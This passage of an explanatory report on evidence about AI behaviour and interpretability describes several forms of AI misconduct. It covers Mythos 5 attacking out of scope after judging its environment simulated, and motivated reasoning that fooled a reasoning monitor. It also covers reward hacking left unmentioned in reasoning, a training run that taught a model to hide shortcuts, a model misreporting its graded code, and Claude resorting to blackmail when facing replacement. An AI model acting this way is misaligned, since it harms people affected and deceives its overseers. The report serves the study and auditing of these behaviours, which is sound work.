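With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in 22 of 25. Anthropic had found very similar results in a different incident. In both, Mythos 5 could describe the harm when asked, but the same information had little effect on what it did.

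AISI's researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that an AI must be running the project because it contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 sometimes even cited the date, 2026, as evidence. It gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, and they all supported the conclusion that let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured it because it helps models finish tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for the role of training is indirect, because they lacked detailed information about it.

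Motivated reasoning can mislead other investigators too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the fact. It found that the monitor would have missed the software package incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Using AI to search millions of transcripts for misconduct could have the same weakness.

### Did the newer models improve?

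Both organisations tested whether newer models would behave the same way. Anthropic's September replication used an exercise whose only solution was out of scope. AISI wrote 100 new scenarios in which the model had already tried and failed to solve an exercise by other means.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercise | Attempt to deliver harmful code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
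| Mythos 5 | about 80% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | about 30% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0.3% |

Opus 5.5, which is newer still, never tried to deliver harmful code in AISI's scenarios. The two tests show a change in the same direction, but their rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ so much that neither test's rates should be taken as a prediction of how those models will behave elsewhere.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement. It says Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which aims to make a model reliably act as intended, may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In AISI's report, Järviniemi and colleagues do write that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, and they think greater awareness of being tested may partly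 explain Opus 5.5's results.

Anthropic had made a similar suggestion about training in September, with some experimental support. But it was cautious about its replication, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The positions are closer than the press coverage implies. Training may well have contributed, even if it is impossible to say how much.

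Recognising a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. A model that recognises a simulation may attack because nobody can get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% it wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. A model that recognises a test of its alignment may instead behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its alignment was being tested, while the newer Anthropic models suggested this much more often.

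When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the reasons it gave were usually practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Better training should produce reasons like these, but a model that behaved well because it thought it was being tested could give them too.

An experiment on the models' internal activity could provide much better evidence. Researchers could suppress the patterns associated with noticing a test and run the newer models through the same scenarios, as Lindsey's team did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the attacks returned, awareness of the test had been preventing them, and if they did not, the case that training had stopped them would be much stronger. The researchers would also need to suppress unrelated patterns by the same amount, to check that the results did not simply come from damaging the model.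 A second experiment could train two copies of a model, only one of them with the new alignment exercises, and compare them in situations where both were equally aware of being tested.

Anthropic has most of what it needs for the first experiment. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company already uses internal readings to estimate how often awareness of a test shapes a model's choices. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Outsiders cannot work out from transcripts whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, and according to cheema, Anthropic's report on the model gives little or no estimate of either.

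### What outsiders need to see

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, shows how much access can matter. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it. To create the aim, Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to keep quiet about its aim. The model also exploited other flaws described in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would score highly.

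Four teams that knew nothing about this had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show that access to weights made the difference. There was also only one such team, and another might have done better. The invented documents probably made the data more revealing than it would be in a real case, where nobody has written down the fault in advance.

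*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with white-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal activity, can search for failures more efficiently, study what inside the model produces them, and retrain the model to check for abilities that don't normally show. The paper also recommends giving auditors information about how the developer built the model, including its data and internal tests. The 2026 incidents support both recommendations, because outsiders would need internal access to find out why the newer models behaved better and training records to find out where biased reasoning came from.

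Developers have good reasons to hesitate. Anyone who copied the weights of a model like Mythos 5 could run it without safeguards, and every additional person with access makes theft more likely. Transcripts may contain personal information about victims or methods that criminals could reuse. Training methods are also valuable to competitors.

Most of these risks can be reduced without shutting auditors out. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, or send experiments to a system that runs them and returns the results without releasing the weights. Contracts can penalise leaks. AISI and Anthropic dealt with sensitive transcripts by giving redacted copies to a larger group of researchers. However, when auditors work on a developer's own systems, the developer can watch what they look at and end their access. Anthropic also published the transcript of the software package incident, so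 anyone can check its reading of what Mythos 5 wrote, but outsiders would need access to the model to check the NLA results.

METR's 2026 agreements with Anthropic gave it very different amounts of access. For the evaluation of Opus 5.5 it published in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model through an ordinary programming interface. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR studied the model's effect on AI research and did not assess the model's alignment.

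In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for an October review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

The agreement about Anthropic's four incidents comes much closer to what an investigator needs. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention access to weights or internal activity, which METR would need to check the NLA results. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review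 of the British incident.

Redactions can still leave readers unable to judge a conclusion. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason may be sound, but readers have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed, and a court given an incident report with similar gaps would have to trust the report in the same way.

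Developers also decide whether to give outsiders access at all. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in the tests it published in October, but the model was already in use by then.

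## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

Even investigators with full access to a model can reach an explanation that is convincing but false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, say faithfulness is hard to check because people cannot follow the model's logic. People want an explanation for the same reason, so they have nothing to compare it against.

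People can judge whether an explanation looks right, but false explanations often do. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which the maps could still look plausible after the researchers had replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers.

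Building the explanation into the model does not guarantee faithfulness either. Some language models compute attention weights, which seem to show how much each word contributed to an answer. But Madsen and colleagues explain that earlier layers may already have mixed information from different words, so a high weight at one word's position may reflect information from another.

An engineer can often recover from a false explanation, because if it leads to a fix that doesn't work, the fault remains and the engineer tries something else. A court that accepts a false explanation gets no such warning, because once it has closed the case and left the claimant without compensation, nobody reruns the system to see whether it was right. The explanation also probably came from a party that benefits if the court believes it.

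### Four ways to test an explanation

The most direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. If a lender says it refused a loan because of a late payment, an auditor can rerun the application without the late payment. Inside a neural network, researchers can set a pattern of activity to zero, or replace it with activity from another input, and let the rest of the network run as usual. Goel and colleagues used this method to test the refusal pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

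The test can miss real causes and suggest false ones. Networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same output, so researchers may remove a real cause and see no change because another pathway compensates. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect. An artificial edit may also activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, which makes an unimportant component look like a cause.

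An explanation should also do better than simple alternatives. Suppose researchers find a pattern that is strong when a model answers honestly and weak when it lies, and they call it the honesty pattern. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that if the honest examples were also more formal, the pattern may reflect formality instead. Adding casual honest answers and formal lies would separate the two. An explanation should also predict better than guessing. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, an explanation that predicts 82% of its decisions is barely more accurate than always guessing "refused".

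When researchers test an explanation on the same examples they used to find it, the result partly reflects chance, so they should repeat the test on new data. Ideally, the new examples differ from the old ones in the ways that real use will. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. They similarly criticize the pragmatic approach that Nanda and colleagues defend, arguing that success on a practical task supports a wider conclusion only if the task rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere.

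Finally, researchers can run their method on a system where it should find nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A forum should therefore ask how many analyses a company ran before it found the one it presents.

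The interpretability equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues tried this with BERT, an early language model. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of the network. Random weights presumably still pass on traces of the words in a review, and a probe can learn that "terrible" goes with negative reviews.

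The researchers measured significance with

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and b is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 4.8%. The trained network therefore passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20, and a single lucky random network raises p to 9.5%. The later layers did show a growing advantage, which a larger comparison might have confirmed. Other findings survived the test. BERT's middle layers contained more information about parts of speech than random networks did, and the final layers of another model contained more about where places are in the world.

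### Explanations as estimates

Passing this test is a very low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say themselves. They want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the system the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will score a wrong answer. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error:

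L(e) = average over questions q of D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D is the penalty for the difference between the explanation's answer to a question and the system's answer. A question might be "How often would the model refuse if this component were switched off?", and researchers can find the system's answer by switching the component off. They can try only a limited number of questions and inputs, so the explanation should come with a margin of error, as the result of a clinical trial does.

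If two explanations fit the data equally well, more data may not show which is right. Suppose pathways A and B can each produce a refusal without the other. A diagram showing only A may then fit as well as one showing only B. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because the evidence cannot single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues think this causes more trouble in interpretability than the chance matches that produced the salmon result. A company that filed the diagram of A with a regulator could truthfully say that A can produce refusals, but not that A is the reason for them.

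### Information that is present and information that is used

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. For a model that refuses some requests, the levels are:

- **Association:** researchers can predict refusals from the activity in a certain layer. This does not show that the layer produces them.
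- **Intervention:** changing the activity changes how often the model refuses the requests they tested. This does not show that they have found the only mechanism, or that it works the same way on other requests.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular occasion when the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse. This does not show what would happen with another request.

Researchers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports. In a typical case, researchers write that a model "encodes" a concept when they have only shown that they can predict the concept from the model's activity. Language models did most of the classifying and agreed with each other only moderately. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases are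 not counted as overclaiming. Joshi and colleagues warn that the result does not make the papers' findings untrustworthy. The risk of being misled is greatest for an outsider, such as a policymaker who takes a paper's summary at face value.

A neural network can contain information that has little effect on its decisions. In a hypothetical case, a lender's network does not receive applicants' sex as an input. Auditors train a probe to predict sex from the network's internal activity, and it is correct for 95% of 10,000 new applicants, half of them women. The auditors then edit the activity until the probe does no better than guessing, and rerun every application. The decision changes for 100 applicants, or 1%.

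The probe's 95% accuracy proves that the activity contains information about sex, since guessing would be right only half the time. It does not prove that the network uses this information, or even that training put it there. Occupation and working hours can reveal a person's sex, and a network with random weights might pass on enough information about both for a probe to reach 90%.

The edit changed 1% of decisions, but the auditors can't attribute those changes to sex until they show that the edit didn't simply damage the network. They could remove an equal amount of activity unrelated to sex and rerun the applications. If that also changed about 100 decisions, they would have no good evidence that sex mattered.

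The lender cannot cite the 1% as proof that its network hardly uses sex, because a second pathway may carry the same information, as in the hydra effect. The auditors could look for such a pathway by training a new probe on later layers of the edited network. If that probe can still identify women, the edit did not remove the information.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the lender originally refused 1,000 of the 5,000 women, and all 100 changes turn a woman's refusal into an approval. Then one in ten of the refused women would have got a loan if the network had lacked this information. If the changes help and harm men and women about equally, the edit more likely caused them by damaging the network.

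Even if no decision changed, the lender might still be treating women unfairly. The network could penalise part-time work directly, without inferring anyone's sex, and refuse more women as a result. Auditors would find this without the probe, by comparing outcomes for men and women.

### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may leave out what determined the answer, so it is better for investigators to treat it as a claim to check than as an explanation.

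*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options, or a note that gave the answer and said it came from unauthorised access. When the hint switched the model's answer to the one it pointed to, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

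In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks whose scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The model learned to exploit this flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six sets of tasks, it mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

The hint experiment is convincing because the researchers changed the cause themselves. They knew that the hint had influenced the answer, so they could tell that reasoning that didn't mention it was incomplete. The exact rates at which models acknowledge hints are less certain. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of influenced answers. This test used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement than the original, and the model may have changed between the two. Even so, the model did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of influenced answers.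 *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than models not trained to reason.

A model can also follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without mentioning it, but an agent on a thousand-step task probably has to write down much of its plan. Investigators can therefore learn a lot from an agent's transcript. An admission of wrongdoing in the transcript is a good lead, though the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

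Silence is even weaker evidence if training has discouraged admissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

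If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This single small comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

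A model's statements about its finished work are easier to check, because investigators can inspect the work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model's account made it look as if the automatic graders had accused it wrongly. But the numbers in its code differed from the ones it said it had used, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days, but anyone with the code can make the same comparison.

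Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch story, OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

### Tools that translate activity into text

Tools such as Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) can help researchers learn what a model does not say, but they can also invent content. Readers may find a fluent sentence more persuasive than a chart of the same internal activity, and they have no easy way to notice what was invented.

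How much this matters depends on how often the tool invents the specific thing investigators are looking for. In Anthropic's inquiry into Mythos 5, the NLA described something real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its environment simulated. If the tool invented such descriptions at 5% of steps, about 12 of the 44 would be false, and at 19%, all 44 could be. An error rate of 4% would account for every answer in which the NLA described the model as making excuses.

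Investigators could measure the tool's error rate by running it on cases where they already know the answer. They might give a model thousands of tasks it has no reason to think are real and count how often the tool still describes a real system. They could then add obvious signs that the tasks are real and count how often the tool misses them. They should also try the tool on a random network. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic descriptions of a network's components could score well even when the underlying structure was random.

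Even a description that survives these checks shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it.

### How much proof to ask for

No single standard suits every forum, because a mistake does more harm in some than in others. A regulator who opens an unnecessary inquiry wastes some staff time, while a court that wrongly finds discrimination may ruin a business. The standards below are a proposal, not current law.

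| Decision | Evidence the forum could reasonably ask for | What should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator considers opening an inquiry | A probe that beats guessing and random networks, or an admission in a model's reasoning | A plausible story with no test behind it |
| An applicant disputes a refusal | A rerun of that person's own application with the disputed fact changed | An average over other applicants |
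| A civil court decides whether to award compensation | A change to the supposed cause, with a check for damage, on cases like the claimant's | A probe result alone |
| A court or regulator considers a severe penalty | The same result on new data, with simple rivals ruled out and error rates measured, plus evidence from records or outcomes | Any single interpretability method |
| A safety body decides whether a model lacks a dangerous tendency | Several methods that have each found the tendency in models where testers planted it | A search that found nothing |

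The last standard, the reverse of the salmon test, is that a method should find something when there is something to find. Otherwise, finding nothing in a new model isn't reassuring. In the trial by Marks and colleagues, the team without access to the weights or training data missed the aim planted in the model, so finding nothing with similar access would offer little reassurance.

In a civil case, the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the evidence can leave some doubt. But the other side's expert should be able to repeat the test, and the court should know how often the method gives wrong results. American federal courts already consider a technique's known error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence.

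A forum also has to decide who should run the tests. The applicant in the invented case cannot edit the lender's network, so rejecting her complaint because she has not done so would be unreasonable. The lender has the model and can pay for the reruns, the check for damage and the fresh probe, so it should run them if it wants to argue that sex made no difference. If it offers only the 1%, the court can set aside the claim about the network and decide the case on the lender's records and its approval rates for men and women.

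## Recognising when an explanation has become advocacy

A lender's explanation for refusing a loan can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead the applicant, because the lender may have chosen it to make the refusal look reasonable. Advocacy means presenting an account to win support for a conclusion or an interest, whether or not the account is true. It has a proper place in accountability, as when lawyers for a dismissed teacher and for the school argue at a hearing and the judge knows whom each represents. It becomes a problem when someone with a stake in the outcome presents an argument as a neutral account of how a system works.

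An organisation can turn explanation into advocacy by picking the most convenient of several true explanations, giving a false one, using an explanation mainly to win trust, or suggesting that a system is acceptable because the organisation can explain it.

### Choosing among true explanations

In the invented loan example, the applicant has missed one payment. She scores 5 and needs 8. When the lender compares her with a typical approved applicant, her income is the main reason she falls short.

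The lender could instead compare her with someone who has the same income and two years at an address but no missed payments. That person scores 8, so the missed payment accounts for the whole gap of 3 points. The lender can also make income or time at an address account for the whole gap by choosing other people who score 8.

| Who the lender compares her with | Their score | Points lost on income | Points lost on the missed payment | Points lost on the address |
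|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved applicant (€50,000, no missed payments, three years) | 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Same as her, but no missed payments | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Same as her, but earns €45,000 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as her, but five years at the address | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four rows apply the lender's real formula correctly, but they leave very different impressions. A missed payment makes the refusal look like the applicant's own fault, and hardly anyone objects to a lender that considers income. The address, however, invites the complaint that the lender penalises recent immigrants and people who move for work. A lender could avoid this complaint by never using the last comparison. The EU's top court requires organisations to describe the procedure they actually applied, which rules out an invented calculation but not a convenient comparison.

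In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that complex models give the explainer much more room for advocacy. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it. A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision. Repeated dealings can keep people honest, since someone who gives bad reasons loses trust over time, but an applicant may hear from the bank only once.

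This conflict of interest would matter less if each decision had one correct explanation that an examiner could compare with the bank's. Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions by complex models generally have no single correct explanation. Each explanation method depends on a definition of what it means for an input to contribute to a decision, and many definitions are reasonable. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the model and often the group of people the method compares the applicant with.

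Their experiments on standard research data show how much these choices affect explanations. Four popular methods gave conflicting results about which inputs mattered most to one model's prediction about one person. On German credit records with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Two types of model trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions but could produce different explanations even for a patient on whom they agreed. In a small artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with their own group shifted almost all the importance from one input to another.

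Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it is less useful to an applicant who can't query the model and wants to understand her own case. Rerunning her application can confirm that a counterfactual explanation is true, but she still won't know why the bank chose that explanation from a hundred possible ones.

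They expected inherently interpretable models to be less open to manipulation, but knew of no research that had tested this. Simplicity alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the loan formula has only three inputs and the lender can still choose which to blame. The formula itself helps the applicant more than the lender's explanation does, because she can use it to run the comparisons the lender left out.

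### Offering a false explanation

When no true explanation is convenient, an explainer may offer a false one. *When AI Persuades* (2026) treats deliberately misleading explanations as a danger in their own right, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that such explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did.

The earlier regulator example quantifies the damage. The regulator loses 100 if it leaves an unlawful system running and 20 if it withdraws a lawful one. An honest method that flagged 90% of unlawful systems and 10% of lawful ones was worth 12.4 per system.

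Suppose instead that the developer controls the explanation and makes sure that the method flags only 10% of unlawful systems, the same rate as for lawful ones. Out of 100 systems, it flags 2 of the 20 unlawful ones and 8 of the 80 lawful ones. One in five flagged systems is unlawful (2 of 10), and so is one in five of the rest (18 of 90), so the regulator learns nothing from a flag. The regulator can do no better than withdraw everything, with an average loss of 16 per system, the same as without an explanation, so the value of the explanation falls from 12.4 to zero.

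If the regulator knows what has happened, the explanation's value falls to zero but no lower. A regulator that still trusts the method will withdraw the 8 lawful systems it flags, for a loss of 160, and leave 18 unlawful ones running, for a loss of 1,800. The average loss is 19.6 per system, so the regulator would have done better without the explanation.

Nor does the developer have to hide nearly everything. If the method still flags 10% of lawful systems and flags a share d of unlawful ones, following it costs

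0.8 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × (1 − d) × 100 = 21.6 − 20d

per system. This is less than 16 only if d is above 0.28. A developer who reduced the detection rate from 90% to 28% would already have destroyed the explanation's value.

Developers of lawful systems also lose when the regulator can't trust explanations. The regulator withdraws 8 of their 80 systems when it uses the honest method, but all 80 when it has no method it trusts. This gives these developers a strong reason to want a check that no developer controls. For instance, the regulator could run the method on systems it already knows to be unlawful, without telling the developers which ones they are.

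### Using an explanation to win trust

Some explanations persuade people merely by being present. Several recent experiments have tested whether people agree with a language model more often when its answer comes with an explanation. In most of these experiments, the explanation is a passage of text that supports the answer but may have little to do with how the model produced it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults each received eight factual questions, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so participants were already inclined to agree with the wrong answers. When Theta gave no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with its correct answers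 from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources scored an average of 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong, so people evidently could not tell good justifications from bad ones. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 71.4% of correct answers that came without an explanation or sources, but only 28.2% of those that came with an explanation. An organisation could therefore use explanations to discourage further questions.

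Links to sources had a better effect. When Theta gave sources and no explanation, agreement with its wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though people opened a link only about 28% of the time. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

A more persuasive style doesn't necessarily win more agreement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income exceeded a certain level. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the effect seemed to fade as the language became more persuasive. Accuracy didn't change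 significantly. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance came when the AI was wrong. A company that wants people to accept its system may therefore do better with a dry technical explanation than with one that sounds like advertising.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried giving people both sides in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. There were five groups of 25, and each person saw four correct and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each accurate judgement.

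| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accurate judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The group that saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

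Another of their results is more troubling for accountability, because people felt they understood the AI's process best when reading text that had played no part in it. Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, but they said the same of only 56.5% of the written reasoning. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI had answered.

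Explanations don't always raise trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language model that explained its plans and one that didn't. The correctness of the plans affected trust much more. The paper suggests that explanations may have helped people see the planner's limits.

The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that explanations often make people agree with an AI more, including when it is wrong. None of these experiments tested judges or regulators, who have more time and more at stake than online participants paid a few dollars. A court also hears both sides, much like the last group in the table, while an applicant reading the lender's letter at home gets only the lender's side.

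### Treating an explainable system as an acceptable one

Haley Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* (2026), argues that interpretability research from AI companies is also "a form of institutional speech". In her view, almost every major result comes with two arguments. The first is scientific, that the researchers have found a mechanism inside the model. The second is that the company can therefore understand and control its systems, and that the public should trust it to do so. She thinks the bias comes in through emphasis and tone, and doesn't accuse companies of inventing results. Outsiders find this bias hard to correct, she argues, because they lack access to the models. She makes a similar complaint about firms like Goodfire, which sell interpretability rather than models and also profit from the belief that people can learn to understand black-box systems.

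Moller's main example is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a web page that summarises a paper of the same name by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). She points out that the page has a "Try Claude" button at the top. The button proves little, since a company might put one on any page of its website, but her argument about the research itself is worth examining.

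Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling a particular emotion, for each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, which they could strengthen or weaken while the model worked on something else.

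In one test, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

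This is good evidence that the patterns affect behaviour, because the researchers changed them and the behaviour changed. But it doesn't make the behaviour acceptable. A regulator would still want to know how much testing the company did before release and what it would do if a customer's assistant blackmailed someone. Describing the model as desperate may soften the judgement, because people tend to forgive desperate acts. Anthropic also reports that weakening the "nervous" pattern increased blackmail, so someone could just as truthfully give the much less sympathetic description that the model was not nervous enough.

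On this page, Anthropic comes closest to the reassurance that Moller describes when it suggests that developers could monitor these patterns for early warning of misbehaviour. The blackmail experiment doesn't show that this would work, because raising or lowering a pattern in a test can't establish how often a monitor would catch real misconduct or flag harmless conversations. A useful monitor would have to do the first without constantly doing the second. Anthropic does present monitoring as a possibility, and states that the study does not show whether language models feel anything.

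A company's interest in a result is a reason to check it, but doesn't refute it. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross offer a more useful criticism, because it concerns the evidence and would apply whoever had published the study. They object to the paper's term "functional emotions", arguing that human emotions do more than influence what someone says or does. Fear, for example, reorganises a person's thinking, narrowing attention and speeding up decisions for as long as the threat lasts. They see no evidence of a similar reorganisation in Claude, and think the researchers may have found representations of the concepts of emotions rather than states that function as emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues do say that functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones. Even so, the term is likely to lead a casual reader to believe more than the experiments support.

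Companies also publish results that embarrass them, which is evidence that their research is not only marketing. Anthropic reported the blackmail, and later withdrew its own convenient explanation of why Claude had attacked real computer systems. Google described how a training mistake had taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

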